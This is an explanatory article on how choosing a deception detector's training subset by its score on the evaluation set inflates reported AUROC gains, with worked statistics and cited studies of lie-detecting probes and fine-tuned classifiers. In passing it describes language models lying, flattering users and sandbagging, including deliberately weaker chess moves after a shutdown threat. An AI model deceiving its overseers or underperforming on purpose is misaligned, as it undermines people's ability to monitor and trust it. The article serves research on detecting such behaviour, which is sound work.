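# Choosing a detector's training subset on its own evaluation set: why the reported gain is inflated and how to measure it properly

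## What is being chosen, and what a held-out set guarantees

A misbehaviour detector is a classifier that scores how likely a language model's response is to be a lie, an act of sabotage or something else the model's operators want to catch. Its input is either the text of the response or the model's internal activations while writing it. The detector is trained on labelled examples from datasets that each cover a different kind of misbehaviour, such as flattery, feigned incompetence or concealed trades. The developer has to choose which kinds to train on and then measure whether the choice was good. Using the same data for both steps inflates the reported gain.

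Many detectors are probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations, the vectors that each layer of the network computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the most familiar kind, the linear probe, as a logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer adds to. If h is that vector, the probe's score is σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means finding the weights w and b that best separate the labelled lies from the labelled honest responses. Other detectors are whole language models that researchers fine-tune on labelled examples to answer the question "did you lie?".

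Suppose a team has a labelled dataset for each of eight training behaviours: sycophancy, factual lies under pressure, denial of an ability, deliberate underperformance, misleading explanations of reasoning, role-played deceit, bluffing in games and false reports about tool use. It also has one evaluation set of 200 deceptive and 200 honest responses from a scenario that none of the eight covers, which makes the set out-of-distribution (OOD). Each behaviour can be included in the training data or left out, which gives 2⁸ − 1 = 255 possible training subsets, excluding the empty one.

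To compare detectors the team needs a measure that works across different score scales. The usual one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example x⁺ (here a lie) gets a higher score s than a random negative one x⁻, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s(x⁺) > s(x⁻)) + ½ P(s(x⁺) = s(x⁻))

To compute AUROC, one pairs every lie with every honest response and finds the fraction of pairs in which the lie scores higher. If three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest responses score 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that honest responses tend to score higher than lies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) preferred AUROC to accuracy because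 accuracy depends on a threshold, and a detector with badly calibrated probabilities can rank responses well but have low accuracy at the wrong threshold. However, a good AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold.

Labelled data has three uses here. Fitting data determine the detector's weights. Researchers use a selection set, which most machine-learning papers call a validation set, to choose between candidate detectors, including which layer to read, when to stop training, and which behaviours to include. They use a test set only to score the detector they have already chosen. Both selection sets and test sets are "held-out", since neither is used for fitting. In the invented case, the team fits the detector on the eight behaviour datasets and holds out the 400 evaluation responses. Whether those 400 are a selection set or a test set depends on how the team uses them, which can't be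 determined from the file alone.

### Why researchers search subsets

The team chooses among its eight datasets because detectors carry over very unevenly from one behaviour to another. If all lies looked alike inside a model, the team would pool the datasets and train once. The study by Hopkins and colleagues, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in August 2026, gives a good idea of how uneven the transfer is.

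They put open-weight models into 12 settings that push or tempt a model to lie, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples across eight model families. A response became a candidate lie when it contradicted the same model's answer to a neutral version of the question. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates and changed roughly a quarter of the labels, so some labels are surely still wrong. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half.

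Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types in the training half. On the unseen types, AUROC levelled off at about 0.70 to 0.75 even with more training, and the fine-tuned detector barely beat the same model with a plain prompt.

Transfer varied widely around those averages. Detectors for sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion, transferred reasonably well to other variants of sycophancy. Detectors trained on other types of lie almost entirely failed to catch sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. But training on one setting, ASCII capability denial, transferred well to chess sandbagging, where a model picks a weaker move after the system prompt threatens it with shutdown for playing too well. Both settings involve a claimed inability. Training on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that surface similarity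 between settings predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did.

A researcher who reads this has a reason to train on only some of the eight behaviours. Some may resemble the target, while others may teach the detector to rely on wording that misleads it on the target. Pooling all eight may not help. When Hopkins and colleagues combined datasets to make the training data more diverse, performance on unseen types did not improve. Most of the gain came within the first 50 training steps, or 400 examples, and was limited to the training distribution.

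Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that at first seem more favorable to pooling. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They added a set of sycophantic lies and an "expectation-inverted" set, in which the model is told to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

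Probes trained on any one of the five truth types worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, far below chance. The reversal makes sense because the labels in that probe's training data were the opposite of literal truth. Flipping the sign of every score would turn 0.28 into 0.72, but you would need labels from the new domain to know to do this.

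When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on every domain, about as well as the best single-domain probe for each. This is compatible with the fine-tuning result because they used five-fold cross-validation, which holds out a fifth of the examples at a time and trains on the rest, so every test domain had also supplied training examples. Hopkins and colleagues instead held out whole lie types. Pooling seems to give a detector that covers what is in the pool, but neither study shows that it detects behaviours left out of the pool. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as diverse as possible but warn that coverage is never guaranteed.

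The probes failed even though the activations contained the information they needed. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), probes trained on a single source dataset reached AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tasks and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each target, using only 100 principal components of the activations, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. Each target therefore had a direction that separates lies from honest answers, but training on the source data produced a different one. The choice of training data matters a lot for this reason. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly observes that the eight earlier linear probes it compares differ most in the composition of their training data.

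Newer evidence indicates that the mix matters less than all this suggests. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a training set of 28 families of falsehoods and tested their probes on agents that pursue a hidden side task. In one experiment they fixed the number of training rows and varied the number of families those rows came from, over 10 random orderings of the families. Of 108 comparisons between family counts, 16 showed a clear gain from more families and one showed a clear loss. Nearly all the gains came at 6,000 rows, and most were relative to training on a single family. At 39,000 rows, the number of families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005, whereas adding rows raised it for every type of probe.

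That result is about the number of families, averaged over which ones were included. An average near zero is compatible with one family helping and another hurting, so a researcher can accept the result and still want to search. However, with only 3,000 rows, scores varied widely between runs. For one of the probe designs, they varied most when all 28 families were present and the runs differed only in which rows were drawn. Two training subsets can therefore differ in score for reasons unrelated to their behaviours.

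Ying and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two probes' weight vectors, after reweighting by the covariance of the test data, tracks transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). But computing it requires a probe for the target domain, and training that probe takes labelled examples of the behaviour in question. Without a usable way to predict the best subset, it is natural to try the subsets and look at the scores.

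### The search, step by step

In the invented case the team proceeds as follows.

1. It trains 255 detectors, one for each non-empty subset of the eight behaviours, with the same recipe every time.
2. It scores all 255 on the 400 evaluation responses.
3. It picks the detector with the highest AUROC.
4. It reports that AUROC next to the AUROC of the detector that it trained on all eight behaviours, and presents the difference as the gain from choosing the training data well.

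Suppose the detector trained on all eight behaviours scores 0.80 and the best-scoring detector, trained on three of them, scores 0.85. The write-up then reports an improvement of 0.05 on held-out, out-of-distribution data. The data is held-out because no detector was fitted to any evaluation response, and out-of-distribution because the scenario lies outside all eight behaviours.

The 255 candidates include the detector trained on all eight behaviours, so the highest-scoring one can't score below it. The reported gain must therefore be zero or positive, whichever evaluation set is used.

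The search takes so little compute that it is tempting. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained 640 probes for the family-count experiment alone, two and a half times as many as the team needs. But the number of subsets grows quickly, from 4,095 with twelve behaviours to more than 268 million with 28. With that many, people turn to shortcuts such as dropping one behaviour at a time and keeping the change if the score goes up. An informal version is probably more common than either the full search or these shortcuts. A researcher trains on everything, looks at the evaluation score, suspects that the role-play data are doing harm, removes them and looks again. This is the same procedure with fewer candidates, and it usually leaves no record of how many were tried.

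A score from such a search can legitimately be reported as a ceiling, meaning the best score that any of these subsets achieved when test labels were used to choose among them. Researchers who openly report it this way are doing oracle selection. The team in the example instead presents it as the performance to expect on new data.

### Fitting and choosing

If the team had chosen one detector before anyone looked at the held-out evaluation responses, its AUROC on them would be a fair estimate of its AUROC on further responses from the same source, too high roughly as often as too low. This is true of each of the 255 detectors considered on its own, but not of the highest-scoring one, because the evaluation responses determined which one that was. Its score will tend to be too high.

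*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) gives the standard definition of the problem. Data snooping occurs when someone uses a given set of data "more than once for purposes of inference or model selection". Any good result may then be due to chance rather than the merit of the method. White considered this practically unavoidable with time series, where there is usually only one history to study. A researcher with a single evaluation set for a rare kind of deception has much the same problem.

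The definition also covers choices that involve no fitting, and detector papers make many of these, such as which layer to use. Ying and colleagues compared layers, probe types, ways of combining tokens and strengths of regularisation, and kept the combination with the best cross-domain AUROC on their five truth types. They then reported cross-domain AUROC on those same truth types. This tuning is unlikely to have produced a gap as wide as the one between 0.99 and 0.55. Still, the high scores come from data that guided the design, while the sycophancy data played no part in that choice. By contrast, for their linear probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one probe per layer and averaged those whose training loss fell below 0.6, which requires no evaluation labels.

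So "not used for fitting" and "not used for choosing" are separate claims, and both must be true of a test set. A "fresh set" is a test set that has also not influenced any earlier choice, whether made by a program or by a person who looked at the results. The team's evaluation set is not fresh, because the team's search used its labels to make eight choices, one per behaviour, that determined the training data and therefore the final detector's weights.

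## Why the winning subset's score is too high

Each of the team's 255 AUROCs is a measurement on a limited number of responses, so part of it is luck. Write the measured score of subset k as

M_k = q_k + ε_k

Here q_k is the true quality of the detector trained on that subset, meaning the AUROC it would reach on unlimited responses from the same source. The error ε_k comes from scoring it on these particular responses, which may include lies that are unusually easy or hard for the detector. Each subset's error averages zero over many evaluation sets. But the team keeps only the subset with the largest M_k, which favors a high ε_k as well as a high q_k, so the winner's error is positive on average. That average is the selection inflation.

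Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, whoever follows the recommendation should expect to be disappointed on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints their main examples and adds a short proof. Let w be the subset with the highest measured score and b the subset that is truly best. Then

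M_w − q_w ≥ M_w − q_b ≥ M_b − q_b

The left inequality holds because no subset is truly better than b, and the right one because no subset scored higher than w. The last term has an expected value of zero, since the evaluation responses had no influence on which subset is truly best. So the expected value of M_w − q_w can't be negative. The proof assumes only that the scores are unbiased, so it holds for any number of candidates and any error distribution, whether or not the errors are independent. It doesn't show how large the expected gap between M_w and q_w is.

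The middle term, M_w − q_b, is one of two biases that Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish in *Valuing Winners* for randomized experiments where the experimenter adopts the best-performing treatment. It compares the winner's score with the true value of the best treatment. The other bias, M_w − q_w, compares the winner's score with the winner's own true value. A team that will deploy the winner needs this second comparison, which is selection inflation. The two differ by q_b − q_w, the quality lost by failing to pick the best subset.

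### The expected maximum of K scores

To estimate the inflation, first suppose that all K detectors have the same true AUROC and that their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The winner is then the detector with the largest error, and its expected inflation is σκ_K, where κ_K is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

The chance that one draw falls below x is Φ(x), the normal cumulative distribution function, so the chance that all K do is Φ(x)^K. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and its mean is

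κ_K = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all x. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general version for any rank and evaluates it numerically. As a quick check, Chen and Tyler (1999) found that Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/K)) is a close approximation. For 255 subsets it gives 2.81, against 2.82 from the integral.

| Training behaviours | Subsets K | κ_K | √(2 ln K) |
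|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 2.06 | 2.62 |
| 8 | 255 | 2.82 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 3.25 | 3.72 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 3.6 | 4.08 |

κ grows slowly with the number of subsets. Going from eight behaviours to twelve multiplies the number of subsets by sixteen but raises κ by less than a third. Even a small search therefore produces much of the inflation. In the examples that Ben-Haim reprints, the expected maximum is 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. A researcher who informally tries ten subsets on the evaluation set gets more than half the inflation of the full search over 255.

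The last column of the table gives an upper bound that is easy to compute by hand, σ√(2 ln K). For any positive t, exp(t·max ε) is at most the sum of the K terms exp(t·ε_k), and each of these has expected value exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives

E[max ε] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K). This argument doesn't require the errors to be independent, and it also covers subsets of unequal quality, since the winner's error can't exceed the largest error in the pool. But the bound is loose, and people sometimes treat it as the actual inflation. Hu and Tang (October 2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it is a good approximation only for large K. For four candidates it gives 1.67σ, where the true value is 1.03σ. Their paper studies language-model systems that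 rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small evaluation set, which is formally the same operation as choosing a training subset by its score.

### The error of one AUROC

The remaining ingredient is σ. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave the standard formula for it, working on medical images that readers rated as normal or abnormal. With n₊ lies, n₋ honest responses and a true AUROC of θ,

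σ² = [θ(1 − θ) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₊n₋)

Q₁ is the probability that two random lies both score above one random honest response. Q₂ is the probability that one random lie scores above two random honest responses. The formula includes both because the pairs used to compute an AUROC share responses. A hundred lies and a hundred honest responses make 10,000 pairs, but each lie appears in a hundred of them, so one lie with a low score can be ranked wrongly in up to a hundred pairs.

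Q₁ and Q₂ depend on how the detector's scores are distributed. Hanley and McNeil found that the choice of distribution hardly changes the result, and recommended the values that follow from exponential distributions, because these are simple and slightly cautious at high AUROCs:

Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ)

For the team's 400 responses, with a true AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is 0.022. The examples from here on use a smaller, harder set of 100 lies and 100 honest responses, with a true AUROC of 0.75. For this set, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643, so the three terms in the numerator are 0.19, 3.71 and 7.96. Dividing their sum, 11.86, by 10,000 and taking the square root gives σ = 0.034. If the 10,000 pairs had been independent, σ would have been 0.004, about an eighth of that.

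Suppose all 255 detectors have a true AUROC of 0.75 and their errors are independent. The winner's expected inflation is then 2.82 × 0.0344 = 0.097, so the team would report an AUROC of about 0.85. On new responses, any of the detectors, including the winner, would be expected to score 0.75.

The calculation assumes that the errors are normally distributed, which is reasonable here but not when the true AUROC is close to 1. In their simulations, Hanley and McNeil found that estimated AUROCs are skewed towards 0.5, and more so as the true AUROC approaches 1. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.98 can score at most 0.02 too high, so the normal formula overstates the inflation there.

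### Errors that all candidates share

Independence is the less realistic assumption because the team scores all 255 detectors on the same responses, and many of the detectors share most of their training data. If the evaluation set happens to contain unusually blatant lies, every score goes up. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) covers two curves from the same patients and provides a table for converting the correlation between paired ratings into a correlation between the two areas. The error in the difference between the areas shrinks as their correlation rises.

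Shared luck can't decide which detector wins. Split each error into a common part c and an individual part η_k:

ε_k = c + η_k

If any two errors have correlation ρ, the common part has variance ρσ² and each individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The maximum of c + η_k is c plus the maximum of the η_k, and c averages zero over evaluation sets, so the expected inflation is

κ_K σ √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.8 the individual standard deviation is 0.0344 × √0.2 = 0.0154, and the inflation falls from 0.097 to 0.043.

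Smith and Winkler give an example, which Ben-Haim reprints, with two equally good alternatives. Each one's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the two estimates are independent, at least one is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen estimate is usually too high. If they always move together, both are too high only half the time, and choosing the larger adds no bias.

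The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. The team could estimate it by resampling the 200 responses with replacement many times, rescoring all the detectors on each resample, and measuring how their scores correlate across the resamples. The inflation would be 0.069 at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.022 at ρ = 0.95.

Assuming that all pairs of errors are equally correlated is also a simplification. A detector trained on sycophancy, bluffing and role-play surely makes errors more like those of one trained on the same three behaviours plus a fourth than like those of one trained only on false tool reports. But if every pair of errors has a correlation of at least ρ and the subsets are equally good, the formula with that ρ gives an upper limit on the inflation, by a standard inequality for normal variables.

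In an extreme case, including each behaviour would add its own lucky or unlucky amount to the score, and the best-scoring subset would consist of the behaviours whose amounts were positive. For eight behaviours, the winner's expected lead over the average subset would be 2.26 times the spread between subsets, compared with 2.82 times under the equal-correlation model. With the same spread of 0.0154, the inflation would be 0.035 instead of 0.043, so the overlap between subsets reduces it by about a fifth in this case.

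### When some subsets really are better

So far we have assumed that no subset is truly better than the others. But the team searched because it expected the subsets to differ, and if they do, part of the winner's lead is real.

Suppose the true qualities q_k are normally distributed across subsets with standard deviation s, and the individual errors η_k have standard deviation e, as before. The common error c cancels when subsets are compared, so a subset's measured lead over the average subset is its true lead plus η_k. Measured leads therefore have standard deviation √(s² + e²), and the expected largest of K leads is κ_K √(s² + e²).

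For any single subset, a measured lead of x corresponds to an expected true lead of x·s²/(s² + e²), because that is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. The team chose the winner using nothing but measured scores, so the same share applies to the winner. That splits its lead in two:

real gain over the average subset = κ_K s²/√(s² + e²)

inflation = κ_K e²/√(s² + e²)

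Hu and Tang prove this result for their self-improvement loops and note that it is the breeder's equation from quantitative genetics. When a farmer breeds from the highest-yielding animals, the offspring keep only part of the parents' advantage, because some of the parents had high yields partly by luck.

If s = 0.015 and e = 0.0154, true differences and errors are about equally large. The winner's expected measured lead over the average subset is then 2.82 × 0.0215 = 0.061, of which 0.030 is real and 0.031 is inflation. The search did find a better subset, but the team would report about twice the real improvement. The best subset in the pool has an expected true lead of 2.82 × 0.015 = 0.042, so by picking on noisy scores the team also missed 0.013 of the available improvement.

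The inflation of 0.031 is lower than the 0.043 for equally good subsets. Real differences between subsets always reduce the inflation, because the better a subset really is, the less luck it needs to win. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) likewise stress that the bias is worst when there are many close competitors, and their correction shrinks towards zero as the winner's lead grows.

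Inflation shrinks as the candidates' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2006 paper simulated three alternatives with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, each measured with a standard deviation of 1. It gave an expected disappointment, the average amount by which the winner's measured value exceeds its true value, of 0.22 at Δ = 1 and 0.05 at Δ = 2. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced these figures to an error in the simulation and replaced them with 0.54 and 0.21. Someone choosing among the three alternatives at Δ = 1 picks the best one 73% of the time, but still overstates the value of their choice by more than half a standard deviation on average. Even when the best subset wins, its score tends to be too high, because it is more likely to win when measurement error has raised its score.

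If s and e stay the same, searching more subsets increases the real gain and the inflation by the same factor, because κ multiplies both. A search over twelve behaviours therefore yields more of each than a search over eight.

More evaluation responses do change the ratio. With 400 lies and 400 honest responses, e halves to 0.0077 and the expected measured lead drops from 0.061 to about 0.048. The real part of that lead rises from 0.030 to 0.038, and the inflation falls to 0.010. On average, a team that uses more evaluation responses therefore chooses a better subset but reports a smaller improvement, so comparing papers by their headline gains would favor the worse subset.

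The split relies on true qualities being roughly normal. In runs that Hu and Tang could check against held-out scores, the model overestimated the real share when the true effects had heavy tails. Those tails came from occasional disastrous rewrites. A subset that trains a badly broken detector would have a similar effect here, because it increases s without helping to separate the good subsets near the top.

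### The evaluation behaviours are a sample as well

Whether luck in training counts as error depends on what the team claims. A detector's true quality depends partly on its random seed and on which training rows it happened to see. Quality gained through this luck is real for a team that deploys that exact detector, but it is an error if the team claims that the subset is a good one to train on, because it disappears when someone else retrains on the same subset. Hollinsworth and colleagues saw wide variation of this kind between runs with 3,000 training rows.

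A much larger error of the same type arises when the claim is about behaviours that the team never evaluated. Most detector papers make some such claim, since the reason for testing out of distribution is to learn how the detector will do on misbehaviour that nobody has collected yet. Suppose the team now has m evaluation behaviours and averages the AUROC over them. The score of subset k on behaviour j is then

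M_kj = q_k + f_kj + ε_kj

Here q_k is subset k's average quality over all the behaviours the claim covers. The fit f_kj is how much better or worse subset k does on behaviour j than q_k would suggest, leaving out anything that makes j easy or hard for every subset. For example, training on a denial of an ability might help on an evaluation of chess sandbagging but not on one of flattery.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the fits. If the m behaviours are a random sample of the behaviours the claim covers, the average fit has standard deviation τ/√m, which doesn't depend on the number of responses. With τ = 0.06 and four evaluation behaviours, this standard deviation is 0.03.

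The behaviour-level error of 0.03 is about twice the response-level error of 0.0154 for a single behaviour with 200 responses. Averaging over four behaviours halves the response-level error to 0.0077, so the total error is √(0.03² + 0.0077²) = 0.031. If the team collected ten times as many responses for each behaviour, the total would fall only from 0.0310 to 0.0301. Spreading the original 800 responses over eight behaviours, with 100 responses each, would reduce it to 0.023. Reducing the behaviour-level error alone to 0.01 would require 36 behaviours.

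The Hanley and McNeil standard error does not account for this. It measures how much an AUROC varies because of the random sampling of cases, and it shrinks toward zero as responses are added. A team with 10,000 responses per behaviour could report very narrow confidence intervals around its averages and still have data on only four behaviours.

The effect on the search is worse than the error alone suggests. With s still 0.015, but now measuring the spread of average quality over all behaviours, and a combined error of 0.031, the formulas for the split give the winner an expected lead of about 0.097 over the average subset. This figure matches the inflation for independent errors above only by coincidence. Of the lead, 0.018 carries over to new behaviours and 0.079 is inflation.

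Testing the winner on new responses from the same four behaviours would remove only the response-level luck. The lead would still be about 0.092, which looks like a nearly perfect replication, because the team picked the winner for being good at those four behaviours. The remaining inflation, about 0.074, disappears only when the detector is tested on behaviours that played no part in the choice.

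For a team that only needs to catch those four behaviours, the lead of 0.092 is a fair measure of the gain, and τ counts as error only if the write-up describes the subset as better at detecting deception in general.

The value of 0.06 is invented. Published transfer results suggest that fit varies a lot, but they don't determine τ, because raw differences between behaviours also reflect how hard each behaviour is for every detector. The formula is probably also optimistic because researchers choose evaluation behaviours they can get labels for, rather than drawing them at random. Four variants of sycophancy, for example, are closer to one behaviour than to four, so the effective m is smaller than the number of behaviours tested.

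### 255 tries against one

The team reports the winner's lead over its baseline, the detector trained on all eight behaviours, rather than over the average subset. Hu and Tang define the overstatement of a gain like this as the inflation of the final choice minus the inflation of the starting point. The team named its baseline in advance and measured it once, so the baseline's expected inflation is zero, and the reported gain includes the winner's full inflation. Scoring both detectors on the same responses cancels the luck they share, but it doesn't remove the advantage the winner gets from being picked from 255 subsets.

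The team could give the baseline the same number of tries by training the all-eight detector 255 times, with a different seed and a different draw of rows each time, and keeping the one with the highest evaluation score. That score would also be above the baseline's usual level, even though the set of behaviours never changed. A fair comparison would use the best of 255 scores for both detectors, or measure each detector once on data that wasn't used to select either.

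The baseline may also be better than the average subset, in which case the formula overstates the real gain. In the example with a measured lead of 0.061, suppose that training on all eight behaviours is truly 0.020 better than the average subset. The winner's real advantage over the baseline is then about 0.010, but the team would report about 0.041. If the baseline is 0.030 better, the winner has no real advantage, but the team would still report an improvement of about 0.031 on average.

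Researchers are more likely to try subsets when the baseline's score disappoints them, and a disappointing score is more likely than usual to be low by chance. This can inflate the measured gains further, because every candidate's gain is calculated by subtracting the same baseline score. In Hu and Tang's runs, error from that shared score made up between 40% and 56% of the error variance in a measured gain.

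Searches that drop one behaviour at a time have a related problem, because they keep a harmful change only when measurement error makes it look helpful. Hu and Tang work out the case of a single change whose true effect is a loss of one standard deviation of the measurement error. Such a change appears to help 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. In the worked example, the difference between two detectors has a standard deviation of about 0.022. A change that truly lowers the score by 0.022 would look like a gain of about 0.011, on average, when the researcher keeps it.

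On the team's 400 responses, the winner scored 0.85 and the baseline 0.80. With a standard error of 0.022 and a correlation of 0.8, the individual error is 0.0099, so the expected gain from 255 equally good subsets would be 0.028. The reported gain of 0.05 is larger, which suggests that the subsets do differ. If the baseline is about as good as the average subset, a typical lead of 0.05 corresponds to s ≈ 0.015, which makes roughly 0.034 of the gain real and 0.016 inflation. This estimate of s is weak because it relies on a single maximum, and the spread of all 255 scores would give a better one. Even the 0.034 applies only to further responses from the same scenario. Adding more of those responses can't show whether the winning subset is better at detecting lies in general or just happens to suit that scenario.

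## How large the inflation is when measured

The estimate that the team's gain is inflated by 0.016 comes from a formula that uses an assumed correlation between detectors and a rough guess at how much the subsets differ. Researchers in other areas of machine learning have measured such inflation directly and found values from almost zero to several hundredths of AUROC, depending mostly on what they searched and how much test data they had.

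Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, summarises the early evidence, which came from genetics, where a dataset may cover thousands of genes but few patients. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) showed that choosing genes on the full dataset before cross-validation gives severely biased error estimates, because the held-out patients' labels have already influenced which genes the classifier uses. Varma and Simon (2006) found the same problem when choosing a model, and concluded that an unbiased estimate needs nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the model and an outer loop scores it on data the inner loop never used. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed that searching over a grid of settings overfits the score it is maximising.

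Roth repeated the gene-selection test on general datasets. Choosing features before splitting the data added only 0.001 to AUROC on 72 datasets with fewer features than rows. On 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, it added 0.018 on average and up to 0.10.

### The best of k configurations on 2,047 datasets

That test was one of 29 experiments on data leakage, the flow of test information into a model or its reported score. Roth ran them on up to 2,047 two-class tabular datasets, whose median size was 1,901 rows. The experiment closest to a subset search used 19 configurations (nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five decision trees). For each dataset, Roth drew k of them at random, scored them on the test data and kept the best. Roth then compared that score with the score of a single configuration picked at random and evaluated by ordinary cross-validation.

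| k | Measured AUROC difference | Difference from the k = 1 row | κ_k | Third column ÷ κ_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | −0.002 | 0.019 | 0.56 | 0.034 |
| 5 | +0.022 | 0.043 | 1.16 | 0.037 |
| 10 | +0.040 | 0.061 | 1.54 | 0.040 |
| 19 | +0.044 | 0.065 | 1.84 | 0.035 |

In the first row, k = 1, so neither side involves a choice and the difference should average zero. Roth attributes the −0.021 to noise, but across 2,047 datasets it is about 25 standard errors from zero, so the two sides must differ in some other way that lowers the first side's score. If this offset is the same in every row, subtracting it gives the third column. Dividing that column by κ_k, the expected maximum of k standard normal draws, gives about 0.037 each time, so the configurations' scores behave like draws with that standard deviation.

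This spread combines error with real differences between configurations, and only the error produces inflation. Choosing among ten configurations on separate validation data would also beat a random pick, because some configurations are better. We therefore can't tell from the spread alone how much of the 0.040 is inflation.

Roth estimates a noise share of about 90% at the median dataset size, using random seeds to measure noise. Keeping the best of ten seeds raised AUROC by 0.045, about as much as choosing among ten configurations. But in a second experiment in the same paper, the gain from ten seeds was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression. Using 0.016 instead would cut the noise share to 40%. Seeds are also an imperfect measure of noise, because logistic regression gives the same model for every seed, but two logistic regressions with different settings still make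 different errors on a finite test set.

Dataset size is a better guide, because error shrinks as rows are added and real differences mostly don't. In Roth's subsampling experiment, choosing by test score gained 0.126 at 50 rows, 0.074 at 200, 0.050 at 1,000 and 0.035 at 100,000. Roth accepts that nearly all of the gain at 100,000 rows is real. If the real gain is about 0.035 at every size, the inflation is roughly 0.09 at 50 rows, 0.04 at 200 and 0.015 at 1,000. It therefore shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rows, as expected. This calculation is crude, because the larger sizes involve fewer datasets and a model's real advantage can change with the amount of training data. Still, it suggests that most of the 0.040 gain at the median dataset size is real, contrary to Roth's estimate.

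### A search scored two ways

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, isolated the inflation more directly, after finding the problem in their own software, Orcetra. This automated machine learning (AutoML) program tries many models and settings on a table of data within a time limit and keeps the best. It scored every candidate on the test data and reported the highest score. On 513 datasets, it came first 57.1% of the time against AutoGluon and FLAML, two established systems that chose their models using only training data. A sign test against FLAML gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵. Zhang and Zhao point out that such a test shows only that a difference has a consistent sign, which is also true of selection inflation.

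A corrected run scored each candidate on both a validation set and the test set, but used only the validation scores to choose. The highest test score in that search can then be compared with the test score of the chosen candidate. The chosen candidate's test score is unbiased because the test labels weren't used to choose it. The two sets are of similar size, so choosing by either one should give about equally good candidates on average. The difference between the two test scores is therefore close to the selection inflation.

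Averaged over 58 classification datasets, the difference was 0.11 percentage points of accuracy when choosing among the first two candidates, 0.13 among the first ten and 0.27 among the first 80. Few searches reached 80 candidates, so the last figure partly reflects shorter searches. The σ√(2 ln K) bound was 1.30 points, about five times the measured 0.27.

Part of that factor of five arises because Zhang and Zhao computed the bound for about 40 candidates, while the median search in the corrected run reached only 16. The expected maximum of 16 independent draws is 1.77σ, which lowers the bound from 1.30 to about 0.85. The remaining factor of three comes from errors that the candidates share and from real differences between them. If shared errors were the only reason, the correlation between the candidates' errors would have to be about 0.9.

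The inflation also varied widely across datasets. It was exactly zero on two thirds of the datasets with paired scores, usually because the same candidate scored best on both validation and test, but it reached 3.25 points on one dataset.

Even a small average inflation can decide a close comparison. In the original benchmark, Orcetra's median lead over its better competitor on classification tasks was 0.10 points, and choosing by test score raised its win rate by 4.8 percentage points. On the datasets that Zhang and Zhao reran, the win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, mostly because Orcetra had originally used far more computing time than its rivals. They released the preprint before finishing the corrected run, so these numbers may still change.

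### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Some test sets have remained reliable under much heavier use. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet benchmarks for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set.

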